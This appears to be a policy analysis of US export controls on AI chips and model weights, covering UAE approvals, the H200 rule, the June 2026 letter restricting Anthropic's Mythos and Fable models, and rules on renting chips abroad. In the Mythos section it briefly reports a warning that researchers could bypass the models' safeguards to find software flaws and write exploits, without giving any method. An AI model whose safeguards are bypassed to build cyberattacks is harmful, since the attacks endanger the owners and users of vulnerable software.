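Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, in 2024, and the American and Emirati governments backed the deal with security assurances. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that year that the company was considering keeping chips and model weights in a separate part of the data centre with its own restrictions on entry. Axios reported in December 2024 that the licence for a Microsoft-run site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) required the company to keep out staff from countries under an American arms embargo.

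In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. The Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September. Microsoft wrote that it used the chips to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own, so copies of some closed models' weights were presumably already in the Gulf.

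Later that month the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but the department did not publish them, so the public does not know whether the licences limit outgoing data, who inspects the sites or whether any term concerns weights. G42 has described its own security measures, which it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, but that description does not show what its licence requires.

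The UAE rule of 14 July 2026 is more open about who may receive chips. According to Mondaq, BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, except for a published list of approved entities:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, for 270 days
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

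If the 270 days run from publication, G42 and Core42 have until 10 April 2027 to become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. MGX, an Emirati investment company, is not on the list, but BIS will look favourably on licence applications that involve it. Other companies can apply for approval, and BIS has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers how well the applicant can comply with the rules and whether it has complied before.

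The binding text allowed exports without a licence only for the less powerful of the two advanced chip classes. For the more powerful class, BIS said in its explanation of the rule that it would not enforce the licence requirement when the final recipient and all end users were approved entities. A company building a data centre with the more powerful chips was therefore relying on BIS's promise not to enforce that requirement. Holland & Knight reports that the November rule required a licence for exports to the UAE, with an exception for approved entities.

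These published terms specify who may receive chips but not how recipients must guard the weights. OpenAI can install chips in Abu Dhabi without a licence, and it needs no general licence to send its weights there now that ECCN 4E091 is gone.

### H200 chips and the weights trained on them

On 15 January 2026 BIS changed its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. It had presumed that it would refuse every application, and it now considers them case by case. The rule, printed in the Federal Register (2026), applies to chips below two limits, one on the speed of their memory and one on total processing performance, or TPP:

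TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The formula uses the manufacturer's peak speed. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The H200 has the same TPP, below the limit of 21,000, and AMD's MI325X is just under the limit at 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it does not qualify.

Exporters also have to show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of the total American customers have received. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau. A laboratory in the United States with no financial interest in the sale has to test a sample from each shipment.

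BIS kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A Shanghai company could therefore get approval to install H200s at home, where American inspectors are unlikely to get in, but could expect a refusal for the same chips in Malaysia.

The condition on weights applies if the buyer rents out the chips. The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its rental customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. The buyer and its customers also may not give military users, or others banned under American export rules, remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips. Both terms cover Chinese models as well as American ones.

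A company that bought H200s and trained models only for itself would seem to fall outside the condition, because it would not be renting anything out. BIS did not define "trained on", so a company could dispute whether a short fine-tuning run counts. Chinese developers also often publish their weights. A developer that trained a model on rented H200s and posted it on Hugging Face would be passing the weights to everyone who downloaded them, none of whom appeared in the application. The rule has no exception for open release, but BIS seems very unlikely to enforce the condition against people who download a public file.

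Verification is much weaker for weights than for chips. The laboratory can measure a chip's TPP before it leaves the United States, but the weights do not exist yet. Once the chips are in China, a customer can quickly copy a finished model to another company, and the exporter relies on the buyer to detect and report this. BIS can confirm the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", though its most practical response to a violation would be to refuse the next shipment.

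### The letter about Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or making them available to any foreign person. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, reports that the requirement covered foreign persons everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, another American company had warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

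Anthropic said it could not block foreign persons alone at short notice, so it switched the models off for all users worldwide. An API key identifies a customer's account but not the nationality of the person using it. An American hospital with one Canadian programmer would have had to stop that programmer from using the model, and Anthropic would have needed a way to check that it had.

Two weeks later Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic confirmed that the government had approved the model's use by a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The second letter did not exempt Fable 5. Mayer Brown's account ends there, with a lawsuit still open in which Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, had asked a court to cancel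 the order.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a company directly that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on the EAR, which let BIS require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

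Mayer Brown considers the letter novel in several ways. The 2025 rule controlled a model's weights, whereas the letter treated the model itself as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something, and the letter did not identify what that was. The definition includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to products like Claude.

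In the letter, the department also treated use of a model through an API as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export if the user received no code or technology, and cloud companies had built their businesses on that advice. It was also unusual for the department to restrict a customer in Canada on the military-intelligence ground, which is tied to particular countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported ability to support cyberattacks gave the department factual grounds for concern. The letter can be read more narrowly, as an attempt to restrict that ability rather than to claim authority over AI models in general.

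For custody, the letter is most notable for how quickly it worked. Anthropic controlled the service and could stop it. No government could have stopped the use of Kimi K3 this way, because its weights were published. But stopping Anthropic's service hurt every customer, including American ones, and the letter did not make the weights harder to steal.

On 26 June another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request but without an order. This was less disruptive because no existing customers lost access to the models. Customers who were left out also had no order to challenge in court. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that all developers would know in advance when they needed a licence.

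### Renting chips in another country

American rules already barred companies from China and the other countries under an American arms embargo from buying the most advanced chips without a licence. Many Chinese companies rented them instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served customers in China.

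Since 19 November 2026, suppliers of advanced chips to a foreign data centre have needed a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. A local subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS adds up what all such customers receive at the site and at any other sites that share its work. The limit is equivalent to 758 H100s or 334 B200s, less than half of what the 2025 rule would have let a customer buy in a year without a licence.

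If 758 H100s averaged 400 trillion operations a second each, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the 2025 threshold for controlled weights. The limit therefore rules out training a frontier model from scratch at one site, but it allows much of the later work. DeepSeek's reported cost and rental price imply that the reinforcement learning and data creation for R1 took about 147,000 accelerator-hours, which 758 chips could complete in eight days. The chips also have about 60 terabytes of memory in total, enough for 30 copies of a 2-terabyte model before setting any aside for customers' conversations. A Chinese company could legally rent that many chips to fine-tune or run a model, whether it had downloaded the weights or stolen them.

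A company might also rent smaller amounts from several operators. BIS counts data centres together if they are linked, even if only digitally, so that they work as a unified whole. Training one model across ten sites would probably link them, but running a separate copy of a finished model at each site, with its own customers, might not.

BIS expects the seller to look into its customer's customers by obtaining the data centre's screening records, including checks on whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Holland & Knight notes that the control also covers customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A Singaporean start-up could therefore count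 towards the limit if it rented chips to build a model for a client in Beijing.

Systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The same chips can train a language model, so the data centre would have to keep checking what its customer was running.

BIS also tried to cover changes of use after delivery. If a data centre later starts serving companies from embargoed countries above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chips. According to National Law Review (2026), suppliers that ship without a licence must tell recipients about the rule on later changes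 of use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on what it shipped and to whom. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or less favourable treatment under American export rules.

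### The dispute over BIS's authority

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Lawyers are less sure that BIS had the power to close them without a new law.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites BIS's earlier guidance that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it sent its customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services but that Congress has not passed. The bureau's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement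 within the government.

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls. A company barred from buying a chip gets the same benefit by renting it, and the licence formally applies to the movement or use of the chip, not to the rental service. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use within a foreign country as a transfer that needs a licence. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reads the rule as narrowing but not abolishing the old guidance on cloud services.

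This argument seems strongest when an American supplier ships new chips and knows who will use them. It is weaker for an operator in Malaysia that bought its chips legally two years ago and has kept the same customers since. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

BIS also wrote that a 2023 rule had always required a licence if a company from an embargoed country was the buyer or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier deployments significant but contestable. Operators that relied on the old guidance now have to decide whether to report deployments they thought were legal.

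### Attaching conditions on weights to chip licences

BIS could still control weights abroad by attaching terms to its chip licences, as it did in the H200 rule. To get chips, a foreign operator might have to accept a limit on outgoing data or agree to inspections like those in the 2025 rule. It would have a strong reason to comply while it needed more chips.

The companies most likely to hold American weights abroad often need no chip licence. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI are on the approved list for the UAE. In the five newly controlled countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt, and the monthly reports on their shipments cover chips, quantities and recipients but not weights. BIS also requires no licence for ordinary chip sales to these companies in most allied countries. BIS could make a place on the UAE list depend on how a company guards weights, but it has published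 no such condition.

Checking compliance would be no easier than under the 2025 rule, since inspectors could confirm a site's security measures but could not rule out another copy. The main penalty after delivery would again be the loss of future chips, which might not deter a government that wanted a particular model badly enough.

A host government can also reject American conditions. The UAE may accept them because it wants hundreds of thousands of chips, and G42 might become an American company to keep its supply. A country with less to gain, or one that could buy from Chinese suppliers, might refuse to let foreign officials decide who enters a building on its territory.

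### Letters to individual companies

Commerce could send a developer a letter requiring a licence before the developer puts a particular model in a particular country. A letter can address details that a general rule would miss, such as an unusually capable model or a host with close ties to a foreign army. The developer knows where it has sent its official copies, so the government can at least check the developer's records.

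Such a letter works best before the developer sends the first file abroad. Once a foreign host has a readable copy, a letter to the developer can stop further shipments and updates, but neither the letter nor withdrawing the key can remove that copy.

Letters also give other companies little idea of what to expect. If the courts decide that the June letter exceeded the department's authority, later letters issued on the same grounds would be in doubt. A letter limited to weights might be easier to defend than one covering every use of an API, because the developer would at least be sending a file across a border.

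The June letter may also have made foreign governments more eager for local copies. A ministry that depended on Fable 5 lost it because of a decision in Washington, and could reasonably conclude that it needed weights on its own machines or an open-weight model that nobody could switch off.

### Contracts with the host

A developer can use a contract to demand much of what the 2025 rule would have required, including its own staff at the site, limits on outgoing data, outside audits and the right to leave. It can also ask for things a regulator rarely gets, such as continuous access to security logs. Suppliers can use the same contracts to tell data centres about the November rule and obtain the customer records that BIS expects.

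The threat of damages works only if the host has something to lose. Suppose a host expects to make V from a secret copy, the developer has a probability p of discovering it, and a court would award damages of D. Copying does not pay if

p × D > V

The small thief in the GPT-5 example would make $20 million. If the chance of discovery were 5%, damages would have to exceed $400 million to deter him. A large cloud company, if caught, would also lose customers and perhaps its supply of chips, so it has more reason to keep its promise than damages alone would give it.

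A contract gives much less protection when the host's government wants the weights. The government can order the host to hand them over and forbid it to tell the developer. A court in another country might award damages, but the government would keep its copy. Agreements between governments, such as the assurances behind Microsoft's deal with G42, address this risk more directly, but they too depend on each side keeping its word.

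### Serving foreign users from home

The most reliable way to keep weights out of foreign custody is to leave them in an American data centre and let customers abroad use the model through an API. The developer can then close an account without having to recover any files. The text of the November rule concerns exports and foreign data centres, so it does not cover chips in the United States, even when, as the National Law Review notes, a Chinese customer is renting their computing power.

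Distance adds little to the wait for a written answer from a remote model. Abu Dhabi is roughly 11,000 kilometres from the data centres of the eastern United States, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes at least 110 milliseconds. A user would hardly notice that delay in a 500-token answer, which takes 29 seconds to appear at 17 tokens a second. The delay matters more for spoken conversation or for software that sends hundreds of short requests one after another.

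Insiders and distillation would remain risks at home, and a developer would need enough American chips and electricity for the whole world's requests.

The larger objection comes from the customer's country. Its citizens' medical records or its army's plans would have to be sent to the United States, where American authorities might demand them, and the June shutdown showed how suddenly access can end. If an American company operates a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the data can stay in the country, but the company can still stop the service. A government that insists on a model nobody else can switch off must hold the weights itself. It can ask the developer of one of the best closed models to give up custody, or it can download an open-weight model that is several months behind and run it on whatever chips it can get.
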